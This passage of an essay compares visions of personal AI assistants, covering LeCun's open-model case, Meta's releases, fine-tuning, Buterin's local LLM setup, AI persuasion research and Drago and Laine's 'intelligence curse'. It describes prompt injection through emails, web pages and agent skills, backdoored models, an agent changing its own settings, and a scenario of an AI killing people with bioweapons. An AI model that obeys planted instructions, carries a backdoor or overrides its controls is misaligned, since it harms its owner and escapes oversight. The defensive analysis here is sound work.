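The best-known advocate of open models today is Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and for years Meta's chief AI scientist. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records a 2025 conversation in which Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* pressed him on possible contradictions in the case for open source and on its geopolitical consequences. LeCun has since made the case more insistently. His argument starts with what people read and hear, whereas Musk and Altman started with power.

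In a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun said he expects people to put most of their questions to personal assistants that accompany them all day, in smart glasses for example, and hear what they hear. He argues that these assistants will filter nearly everything a person learns and that none of them can be unbiased. If they all come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, those companies' biases will, in his view, shape languages, values and political opinions everywhere. CFA Institute (2026) quotes him saying that we need "a high diversity of AI assistants", for the same reason we need diverse news media. Because most countries cannot build a leading model alone, he wants a shared open one that any company, government or charity can adapt for the people it serves.

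The comparison with the press makes a persuasive case for having many suppliers, but it gives individuals less control than it suggests. Newspaper readers choose among editors but don't instruct them. Likewise, someone choosing among fifty assistants is choosing among fifty sets of values that other people chose. LeCun usually imagines countries, regions and institutions adapting the model. A government that adapts the open model and promotes the result as the national assistant would increase the diversity of assistants worldwide but reduce it within its own country. Published weights are a safeguard because dissatisfied citizens can build or download something else, but only if they know how and are allowed to.

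AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, which LeCun advises, more directly supports individuals having their own AI. Under the plan, a coalition of more than 200 organisations would train a shared model. One goal is that "a person, organization, or nation can own and control their AI" and use it as they see fit. However, the right to create fully owned versions goes to partners in the consortium, and few people will be partners.

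LeCun thinks that warnings about misuse are greatly exaggerated, and he compares limits on access to AI with attempts to suppress the printing press. He thinks language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, except in coding and mathematics, but coding is a large exception. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Unlike a printing press, an open model can produce such attacks itself, and nobody can recall it after release.

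### Meta opens, closes and partly reopens

Meta has done more than any other large American company to test whether a firm will keep giving away its best models. By LeCun's account in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, this began with weekly debates among Meta's leaders over whether to release Llama 2. LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, strongly favoured release, and Mark Zuckerberg eventually told them to go ahead. According to TechCentral.ie, LeCun saw developers treat the Llama models as a "digital construction kit".

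In a public letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg made a general case for this practice. He wrote that developers need models they can adapt, run privately and keep using even if a supplier changes its mind, and he expected open models to prevail as the open operating system Linux had. He also argued that when everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. Unlike Altman's 2015 argument, which relied on most people being good, this one relies on large organisations staying stronger than individuals. That is hard to combine with the hope that personal assistants will let individuals check large organisations.

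The letter also openly acknowledged Meta's own interest in releasing its models. Meta did not make its money by selling access to them, so releasing them cost it little revenue. Bostrom had described this incentive seven years earlier, writing that a firm may give software away if it profits from something else that the software makes more valuable. This is a sound reason for being open, but it holds only as long as the firm's business does not change.

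By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. LeCun left at the end of that year, after talk of restricting publications. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, as available only through Meta's interface. Meta resumed some open releases later in 2026, but it now decides model by model. People who relied on Llama kept the copies they had but had no claim on its successor.

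### What published weights do and do not transfer

The most certain benefit of open release is that the developer cannot take back or change a user's copy of the model. Users can also run any test they like without the developer watching, and can retrain the model if they dislike how it behaves. Some licences limit what users may do with the model, and Epoch AI classifies such models as open for restricted use.

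Inspecting an open model is of limited use, because nobody can read political views or commercial preferences from its weights. A user can compare the model's answers to thousands of questions, but he will find only the tendencies he thought to test for. Developers usually don't release the training data or the reasons for their choices. LeCun himself makes this complaint about open-weight models: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

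Users also need a computer that can run the weights. Bostrom noted in 2017 that free software equalises welfare only among people with the hardware and skill to use it, and the largest models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Most people will therefore use an open model through a hosting company, although running smaller models at home is central to Buterin's proposal. The host can watch the conversation and cut the user off, much as the developer of a closed model could. But several hosts can offer the same weights, so a user who distrusts one can move to another and keep the same assistant, which is not possible with a closed model. *How far behind are open models?* notes, however, that some hosts may serve a degraded version of the model.

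Downloading a model also does not give its owner the next version. The model has no information about new laws, software or methods of attack unless its owner supplies it or retrains the model. A custody lawyer can connect her model to a legal database, but she cannot make it reason as well as one released a year later.

### Fitting a model to one person or firm

Suppose a two-partner family-law practice wants its own assistant. It downloads an open model and collects 1,500 letters it has sent to clients and courts, each paired with the facts that prompted it. In fine-tuning, the model drafts a letter from the facts, the software compares the draft with the real letter, and the weights are adjusted slightly to make the real letter more likely. In a second round, the partners might mark which of two drafts they prefer, and training would make similar drafts more likely. If they do this on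 their own machine, the clients' files never leave the office.

The firm doesn't have to retrain the whole model. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. One layer of a model might contain a square grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. The method replaces it with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a grid of 4,096 by 8 and *A* is a grid of 8 by 4,096. Only the 65,536 numbers in *A* and *B* change, about 0.4 per cent of the total. A small firm can afford that, and it can store a different addition for each partner.

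The result may write just like the firm without being *loyal*, that is, without trying to do what its principal wants in situations the examples never covered. It may only comply, giving the answers that its instructions and examples call for. For example, the mother's lawyer might send the practice an email with hidden instructions for any AI system reading it to list the weak points in the father's case. None of the 1,500 letters deals with this. A loyal assistant would ignore the instructions and warn the partners, but one that has learned only the firm's tone might list the weak points.

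Old letters also may not reflect what the firm wants. If the partners used to answer slowly, or wrote more aggressively than they now think wise, training on the letters will preserve those habits. It captures what Gabriel calls revealed preferences, which may differ from both the partners' intentions and their clients' interests.

The first results from Project Tapestry give some reason to doubt that deeper loyalty is easy to train. Its researchers continued training a model on material from particular cultures. The model then answered surveys about values differently, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. This shows that a model can learn to describe a set of values without acting on them much more than before. It does not show that personal fine-tuning must fail, because the experiment concerned cultures rather than individuals, and training on marked preferences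 might work better than training on a body of texts. Someone who tunes an assistant would learn more by giving it tasks in which his interests conflict with someone else's, and comparing its behaviour with the untuned model's, than by asking it what it cares about.

Retraining is more reliable at removing obstacles, such as refusals that the developer built in. This makes the model more obedient to its owner, but also to anyone else who has the file, because tuning the weights does not tie the assistant to one principal. A burglar who takes a law firm's computer gets an assistant that knows the firm's methods and will follow his instructions as readily as the firm's.

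### How far behind open models are

An open assistant protects its principal less if other people have something much better. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the gap by taking the score of each leading open model, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the time between the two releases. The open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for this comparison, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

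| Measurement | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks, two Chinese models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

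Epoch AI's figure of four months is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to eight points on its index. The lag varies by model. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored just under 152, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The longer lags on cyber and visual tasks suggest that the general index may understate how far open models are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and similarly finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's average, the true lag would be closer to eight months than four.

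People who run a model on their own computer are even further behind, because the leading open models are too large for most home machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. In the custody case, a father with such a model might be up to a year behind a mother who pays for the best closed one. He would hardly notice the gap with letters and summaries, but it could matter a good deal if the mother's assistant found a hidden asset in a thousand pages of accounts and his did not, or if someone used a newer model to break into his computer.

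Supporters of open models take the lag seriously too. LeCun expects people to use the best system available, and AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* says there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance". That claim seems too strong, because a model four months behind can still do most work, and many people would reasonably give up a few months of progress for a model that cannot be withdrawn. But the claim is right about competition, where being slightly worse can mean losing.

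### Who still depends on whom

Open models will stay four months behind closed ones only if developers keep releasing new ones. If all releases of leading open models stopped and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the lag would reach sixteen months after a year. Users of an open model can keep running it without the developer, but they still depend on the developer to release the next one.

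Few companies can provide strong open models. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, the strongest come mostly from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba has made some of its newer models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through its own interface. Such decisions also affect governments. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 23 national AI projects that build on a disclosed base model. Five use Alibaba's Qwen, though Meta's Llama was much more widely used through 2025. One of the five is K2-Think, a flagship of the United Arab Emirates' effort to have its own AI. Nobody can take K2-Think away from the Emirates, but its makers started from values, data and a design that Alibaba had chosen, and they would need a new base if Alibaba stopped releasing open models.

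Project Tapestry is meant to break this dependence by letting many institutions train the base model together. Each partner trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting weights, but not the data, to be merged. In the first trial, completed in September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models this way. When one site dropped out, the others continued. Merging half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse.

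The trial also showed the inequality that Bostrom had predicted. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. If this happened at a larger scale, the partners with the most computers would shape the common model most, even though every partner could download it. The project plans a small base model for the end of 2026 and an attempt at a frontier model from the summer of 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money. For now, anyone who wants an open assistant close to the frontier depends on at least one of a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give its models away.

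## Buterin: assistants on hardware the user controls

Vitalik Buterin wants people to run their assistants on computers they own, so that no supplier can read their conversations or withdraw the service. But a model that everyone can run is also available to people who would use it for burglary or more serious crimes. Buterin proposes to address this by making attacks less likely to succeed.

### Speeding up defence

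Buterin (2023) called this programme d/acc in *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), still argues for speeding up technology, above all the kinds that help people defend themselves.

Buterin divides defence into four areas. In large-scale physical defence, he cares more about resilient infrastructure, such as satellite internet, than about anti-missile systems, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, germicidal ultraviolet light, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that people can make locally and take as a nose spray. Cyber defence includes hardened operating systems and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are citizens without revealing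 who they are. Info-defence, as he calls it, covers cases where reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is, as they do over misinformation. He likes Community Notes, which shows Twitter readers corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve.

Buterin argues that people need a strong authority to hunt down attackers when attack is easy, but can mostly leave each other alone when defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, which gives a great deal of power to its cantons and has survived partly because of its mountains. Christiano would restrict the activities in which destruction is easier than defence, whereas Buterin hopes to reduce their number. He admits that this won't work everywhere, since people don't want to wear body armour all the time, and that some technologies help both attackers and defenders. For example, a program that finds flaws in software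 helps whoever runs it first.

Buterin also fears that if AI is not widely distributed, the management tools that let a company of 500 people serve a hundred million customers might let a political elite of 500 control a country. But he doubts that people can command superhuman machines for long. He compares such a machine to a slave whose legal owner is eight years old, and thinks the slave would soon talk the child into signing a release. He also expects societies that insist on human control to lose to those that don't. Both are serious problems for any proposal to give people faithful assistants, including his own.

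### An AI on your side

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but barely improves everyone else's defences, even though doctors in it cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters and sensors.

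He roughly estimates that better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, instant warning of infection threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system one and a half times. Together these make a factor of 18, and he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop even measles, in which each case infects some 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. That is true near the top of his range, but after a tenfold cut each case would still infect more than one person. He claims only that a good chance of partial failure would deter the AI from starting such a war, not that people would win it.

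None of this helps if the AI controls every local security force, hacks all the defences at once, or persuades people that they need no defences. To guard against such persuasion, Buterin wants individuals to have AI that runs locally and is "explicitly loyal to them". A superhuman persuader would then face a person with the help of "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links and rumours, as a small forerunner.

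Buterin concedes that universal adoption would be very difficult on the scenario's timetable, but suggests that equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions might be enough. If so, the survival argument supports protecting only a fairly small number of people, and the case for giving everyone an assistant has to rest more on protection from ordinary scams and manipulation.

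*Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the defences would also come from AI. In the scenario, one coalition owns all the best AIs and could withhold a crucial defence or supply a poor version. Buterin grants that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. His programme therefore depends on wide distribution while also trying to make it safe, and it must be well under way before anyone pulls ahead. For that reason he favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence, possibly through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and does not think that speeding up frontier AI development is good just because the results are open.

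### Verdon's case for general acceleration

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, opposes steering technology in this way. Under the pen name Beff Jezos, he helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and Buterin's label is a play on that name. The two men debated in April 2026. Verdon has long argued that civilisations thrive by using more energy and building more intelligence, and that competing builders will find and correct mistakes faster than an authority can foresee them. He also fears concentrated control of AI, but he thinks restrictions are likely to cause it because large companies can comply with rules that would stop a small builder.

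They differ most over how to restrain AI development. The January 2025 essay proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI. It also proposed a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial hardware that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent, as ChainCatcher reported in *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). An accelerationist can fairly ask who would control such a pause. Buterin has a similar worry about his hardware treaty, because he expects military bodies to demand exemptions and thinks granting them could make matters worse.

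Verdon's trust in competition is more plausible for defences that sell, such as secure phones, than for those that mainly benefit people other than the buyer, such as cleaner air in shared buildings, which companies competing for customers have little reason to provide. Buterin points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and that solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate effort. The two men agree on more than their labels suggest, since Buterin also thinks that delaying technology by a decade would do enormous harm. He would still accept delay in some cases. In his polls on three platforms, respondents overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly for a technology too dangerous to release to everyone, though his followers are not a random sample.

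### The system on Buterin's laptop

Buterin describes the assistant he has built for himself in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026). He begins by warning readers not to copy it and assume it is secure.

Buterin runs Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters, at 90 tokens a second on a laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip. The chip's 24 gigabytes of memory can hold this model, which needs about 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, but not the next size up, which has 122 billion parameters and needs about 61. He also tried two machines with 128 gigabytes. The times below assume that a 500-word letter takes about 670 tokens and that the model writes it without lengthy reasoning first.

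| Machine | 35B model, tokens a second | 122B model, tokens a second | Time for a 500-word letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 | 90 | does not fit | 7 seconds |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 51 | 18 | 13 seconds, or 37 with the larger model |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 60 | 22 | 11 seconds, or 30 with the larger model |

Buterin finds models that generate fewer than 50 tokens a second too annoying to be worth using, and the larger model was slower than that on every machine he tried.

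A program called llama-server runs the model, and another called pi gives it tools for tasks such as reading files and searching the web. The laptop also holds Buterin's personal notes and a folder of reference material, including all of Wikipedia and various technical manuals. The more questions the assistant can answer from this folder, the less it reveals about him to search engines. It searches the web through SearXNG, which combines results from several search engines, but he has not yet hidden where those searches come from.

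Most of this runs inside a *sandbox*, a restricted space on the computer. Buterin creates one by typing a short command in a folder, and any program he then starts there can access only that folder and whatever else he has allowed. The father in the custody case could open a sandbox in the folder with his court papers, and the assistant working on them could not read his bank statements in another folder.

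The precautions respond to a weakness in popular agents. Buterin quotes security researchers who warn that OpenClaw, a very popular agent program, can change its own critical settings without asking anyone. In one demonstration, researchers at the firm HiddenLayer told their OpenClaw agent to summarise some web pages, one of which contained malicious instructions to download and run a program. Users can also add *skills*, text files that teach an agent a task, often with programs attached. Buterin quotes researchers who say that roughly 15 per cent of the skills they had seen contained malicious instructions.

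Buterin's own messaging tool lets his assistant read his email and Signal messages and write to him. To write to anyone else, the assistant must show the message in a confirmation window and wait for his approval. With this tool, if the mother's lawyer hides instructions in an email, the father's assistant may still follow them and draft a list of the weak points in his case, but it can't send the list through the tool unless he approves. This protects the father only if he reads messages before approving them, and he may stop reading them carefully when there are dozens a day.

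Buterin recommends that risky actions in general require agreement from both the person and the model. People get tired or tricked, and models make mistakes or fall for attacks designed for them, but he hopes the two fail in different ways. The messaging tool enforces only the person's approval. When he tested it by asking for a scam email, the model refused the first time and urged him to reconsider the second time. He would let the assistant spend up to $100 a day in cryptocurrency without asking, so an unnoticed problem could lose at most about $3,000 a month.

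Buterin still depends on Alibaba, which trained the model he uses. He worries about *backdoors*, hidden behaviour that a creator trains into a model so that it acts in the creator's interest when some trigger appears. A sandbox limits the damage a backdoor can do but does not detect it.

### Who could afford it and keep it running

Nvidia announced laptops with the 5090 chip in January 2025 at a starting price of $2,899, and well-equipped ones usually cost much more. Spread over four years, the starting price comes to about $60 a month before electricity, compared with the $20 a month that OpenAI has long charged for a basic ChatGPT subscription. A well-paid professional or a small law firm could afford such a laptop, but most people in the world could not. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 when it went on sale later in 2025, and Buterin was unimpressed by it.

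Buterin suggests that people who can't afford such a laptop pool their money with friends, buy one machine of similar power and connect to it remotely. At the starting price, five friends would each pay about $12 a month. However, the friend who keeps the machine becomes the supplier and can probably read what the other four ask. Many people might prefer to let a distant company see their questions rather than a friend who knows their spouse.

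The labour may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Buterin switched to an unusual version of Linux, replaced the program that ran his model because it couldn't fit the model on his graphics chip, and wrote the messaging tool himself. That Privacy Guy, who also runs his own models, says in *How does thatprivacyguy use AI* that his system takes a lot of time to set up and that its owner has to be technically competent to manage and secure it. A less competent owner may keep their data from OpenAI but leave the system vulnerable to anyone who sends it a clever email. For now the principal in this proposal is someone with technical skill and spare time, although companies could package the same parts for everyone else.

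### Borrowing a stronger model in private

Even with this equipment, Buterin finds local AI "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most. It handles transcription, translation, summaries and grammar well, and wrote a working game of Snake on the first attempt. It repeatedly failed at a harder cryptographic programming task. He eventually gave that task to Claude, which solved it at once.

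He would therefore keep the local model in charge and let it call on a stronger remote one while revealing as little as possible. Several techniques would work together:

- The local model removes private details from the question before sending it.
- A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets the user show that he has paid without showing who he is, and stops the supplier from linking one question to the next.
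- A *mixnet* passes the request through other computers, so that the supplier can't recognise the user by his internet address.
- The remote model runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that shields its contents from the operator and can prove which program it is running.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working prototype of the last idea. The Stanford group combined protected processors with protected graphics chips, and wrote its own protocol to secure the whole route from the user's machine because no ready-made code existed. Buterin notes that attackers break this kind of hardware all the time, but thinks it still greatly reduces what leaks. Fully homomorphic encryption would be safer because the remote computer would work on data it can't read, but it is so slow today that anyone who could afford to run a model this way could run the same model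 at home.

The content of a question can also identify the user. A father who asks about a hearing in a small town next Tuesday, and mentions two children and a mother who is moving abroad, has nearly identified himself. The local model has to detect such details and remove them without removing so much that the answer suffers. The supplier would know much less about the user, but it could still refuse requests, change the service or close it. Buterin's proposal also includes financial penalties for abusive requests. Another AI model could judge whether a request is abusive under rules agreed in advance.

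### Can a weaker assistant protect its owner?

Buterin is right to take AI persuasion seriously. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points more than a neutral chat, even though they had helped choose the topics and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

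These experiments test the threat but not the defence, because no participant had an AI of their own. They still give some clues about what a defensive assistant would have to do. AI seems to have won mainly by volume. It wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

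A local assistant might therefore help without being cleverer than the persuader, by slowing the conversation or shortening the persuader's messages. But the slowed AI still matched the coached debaters, who moved people by nearly 10 points. And Hackenburg and colleagues restricted what the persuader wrote, whereas an assistant that condenses a long message might keep the best arguments and most of their effect.

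The assistant could also check facts, which people seem to need help with. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, which gives Buterin's laptop time to generate about 2,000 tokens per claim. That is fast enough, but his model may not be accurate enough. It once gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres, when it is 2,768. A stored copy of Wikipedia also can't settle a claim about this morning's news, and a persuader who is caught lying can switch to claims that are true but one-sided.

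Buterin imagined a defender only slightly weaker than the attacker, but models that fit on a home graphics chip may trail the frontier by up to a year. Open weights also let an attacker who guesses which model his target uses download it and test messages on it until one gets through. A secret filter on a company's server may be harder to beat this way. The defender is more likely to succeed against ordinary scams, where it can check a link or payment address against a list of known frauds, than in a long, friendly conversation that its owner is enjoying and does not want interrupted.

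An assistant that filters everything its owner reads is also well placed to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. Running a model on the owner's hardware does not remove the biases it acquired in training. Buterin would like many groups to maintain open scam detectors based on different values, so that users can choose among them.

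When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversation had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. One bad conversation probably does little lasting harm to most people's opinions, though it can still lead someone to lose their savings. For someone who talks to a persuasive system every day, the effect may never fade. A direct test of Buterin's claim would give half the participants an assistant a year older than the persuading AI, and let the persuading AI practise against that assistant first.

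## Drago and Laine: agents that keep people economically needed

Buterin's assistant would protect its owner's privacy and perhaps their opinions, but it would not give anyone a reason to employ them. In their April essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after people largely because they need their work. Drago and Laine therefore want AI that keeps people useful for as long as possible, followed by an economy in which each person has an agent that earns them a living.

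### Why powerful organisations invest in people

The argument has four steps:

1. States, companies and other powerful organisations invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money through their work, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power, for example by voting or rebelling.
2. AI that does almost all work better and more cheaply than people removes the first reason.
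3. Governments that live on oil already have an income that barely depends on their citizens, and many of them neglect their citizens.
4. Governments and companies that live on AI will have the same incentive. By default they will put their money into AI and let schools, wages and welfare decline.

Drago and Laine call this the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" that economists have described in countries rich in oil or minerals.

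Many everyday examples fit the first step. A state that taxes wages earns more if its citizens can read, get to work and trust the courts, and a technology company short of programmers will offer them free meals and do their laundry. For the second step, Drago and Laine imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any of her junior staff, for $10,000 a year per job. She probably won't sack anyone at first. She will hire fewer juniors, wait for a bad quarter to announce layoffs, and repeat this one level higher with each new system, until only the top executives remain.

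Drago and Laine argue that a job may not survive just because customers prefer a person to do it. Parents may well want a human teacher, but somebody still needs a reason to fund the school. They also doubt that a universal basic income would solve the problem, since a country that taxes its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind a country that doesn't.

### The comparison with oil

Much of the evidence comes from oil states, where outcomes vary more than the word "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea most people stayed in abject poverty, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take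 this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think such rulers' welfare spending depends on the threats they see to their rule.

So oil income does not by itself determine how a government treats its people, because fear of revolt can give rulers some of the incentive to treat people well that reliance on taxes provides elsewhere. This makes AI look more worrying than oil. Oil states still need people to pump the oil, guard it and run the ministries, whereas Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace soldiers and officials too, which would give rulers less reason to fear a revolt.

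Norway is the most successful case, with an oil fund that holds over $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine think few countries could copy it.

Economists also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. According to *Debunking the 'curse of oil'* (2008), Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad concluded that resource wealth neither improves nor worsens a country's institutions. Daw writes in *Natural resources and development* (2025) that the statistical work still lacks consensus. When Drago and Laine announced *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to be useful. Drago and Laine cited political scientists who explain the curse by incentives, and pointed out that one of them, Terry Lynn Karl, has nearly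 5,000 citations for her argument, though this is better evidence that her explanation is popular than that it is right.

The main claim requires only that a government feels less pressure to treat people well when it can do without their taxes and obedience, so it doesn't depend on a general law about oil. *The Intelligence Curse* also supports the claim with older history. Bronze was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large armies of infantry, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Such examples are some evidence of the direction in which incentives push, but little evidence of how many years they take.

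Drago and Laine offer a way to detect the curse early, by tracking where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent. If other governments start to depend on AI companies as much as these two depend on oil, their incentives have probably begun to change.

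### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine would not rely on AI to end the competition that makes these incentives matter. AI might make everyone rich, but rivalry between states has survived every earlier increase in wealth, and people without power can't be sure of keeping their share. A single ruler could end competition, but there would be no remedy if that ruler turned out to be corrupt. Better ways of coordinating might let humanity steer its future together, but Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers before that happens. They would rather change which technologies people build, an approach they call *avert, diffuse, democratise*.

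To *avert* catastrophes, *The Intelligence Curse* adopts defences in the style of Buterin's d/acc. Suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, including new ones. Public health bodies would test sewage for any fast-spreading pathogen, and programmers would use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Drago and Laine expect each defence to fail sometimes, so they want enough of them to catch most dangers. They ask governments to fund the work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines quickly.

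Drago and Laine take the risk of AI catastrophes seriously, but they reject the idea of preventing them by keeping advanced AI in few hands. They oppose a national AI project, a global body with the power to decide who may train which models, and the universal surveillance that Bostrom described as a defence in a world where anyone could cause mass death. They argue that once AI does the work, whoever controls it also controls the economy and no longer needs other people, who would then have no way to force the controller to step down. They cite the Soviet Union, where the state was supposed to wither away according to Marxist theory but grew stronger under Stalin. They add that a disaster would make central control popular, so people who care about liberty should be especially keen to prevent one.

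Like Alexander, Drago and Laine think the case for spreading AI widely depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. They expect progress to be slow enough for other capable AI systems to hinder a rogue one. They would also restrict the AI available to totalitarian states, which is hard without some central authority over chips or models.

The *democratise* part is meant for a time when institutions need people less. It includes campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, digital advocates that convey citizens' opinions to policymakers, and courts and legislatures fast enough to check an executive that uses AI. Governments should also prepare for the possibility that many people earn nothing. For instance, a public fund could own shares in highly automated companies and pay part of the returns directly to citizens.

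### Tools that still need a worker

Personal AI belongs to the *diffuse* part of the plan, which has two stages. In the first, developers build technology that complements workers. A full agent sets goals, understands its situation, plans and acts. Drago and Laine want systems that do some of this and leave the rest to a person. In the custody case, a program that searches a thousand pages of accounts for odd payments makes the father's lawyer more valuable, because she knows which payments will matter to the judge. She would have very little left to do if the program also interviewed the father, drafted the application and filed it.

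They also want better interfaces, including augmented-reality displays and non-surgical brain-computer interfaces, so that people can direct AI quickly enough to be worth keeping. Critch's automated companies drop human checks because the checks slow them down. A faster interface would reduce that incentive but not remove it.

Price matters too. If an AI system that can do most of a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, a company would buy it in place of an employee, but most individuals couldn't afford one to start their own business. Drago and Laine hope that open models will keep any period of such prices short. They also want individuals and small firms to keep control of their data, because information becomes the scarce resource once anyone can buy the analysis cheaply.

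Drago and Laine admit that even a successful first stage could increase inequality. If AI lets an outstanding lawyer handle ten times as many cases, she may take the work of nine others. They argue that as long as a small fraction of people remained economically useful, states would still invest in people to find exceptional talent. But a state might learn to identify promising children early and spend little on the rest.

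### An agent that earns its owner's income

The second stage begins when few people can compete with AI at anything. Each person would then have an agent, aligned in detail to them, that does business for them using their judgement, taste and tacit knowledge (what they know from experience but have never written down). *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts this with most alignment work, which aims at a general account of human values and relies on instructions to cover the differences between users. The agent's earnings would belong to the person, and the state would tax the person's income rather than the agent's activities.

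The tax rule is meant to help restore the incentive in the first step of the argument. Suppose the lawyer's agent earns her $150,000 a year and she pays 30 per cent in tax. The government collects $45,000 a year from her, so it has some reason to want her educated and healthy. If one company ran every custody agent in the country, the government would collect the tax from that company instead and would no longer have this reason to care about the lawyers.

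Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards, or serving as top executives. They concede this sounds silly now, but they want the principle in law before companies are tempted to give AI such roles.

The ban would ensure that every fortune has a human owner, but it would not spread wealth, because one billionaire could own a million agents without breaking it. The tax rule has a similar weakness. If the agent can work without the lawyer, the government could collect the same $45,000 from anyone else who owned it. Her income would then depend on her legal title to the agent, much as a landlord's depends on title to a building, and she would need courts and a legislature to defend it. The intelligence curse is expected to weaken those institutions. Drago and Laine hope that by then the first stage will have given enough people wealth, and a share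 of the AI economy, to protect such rights.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

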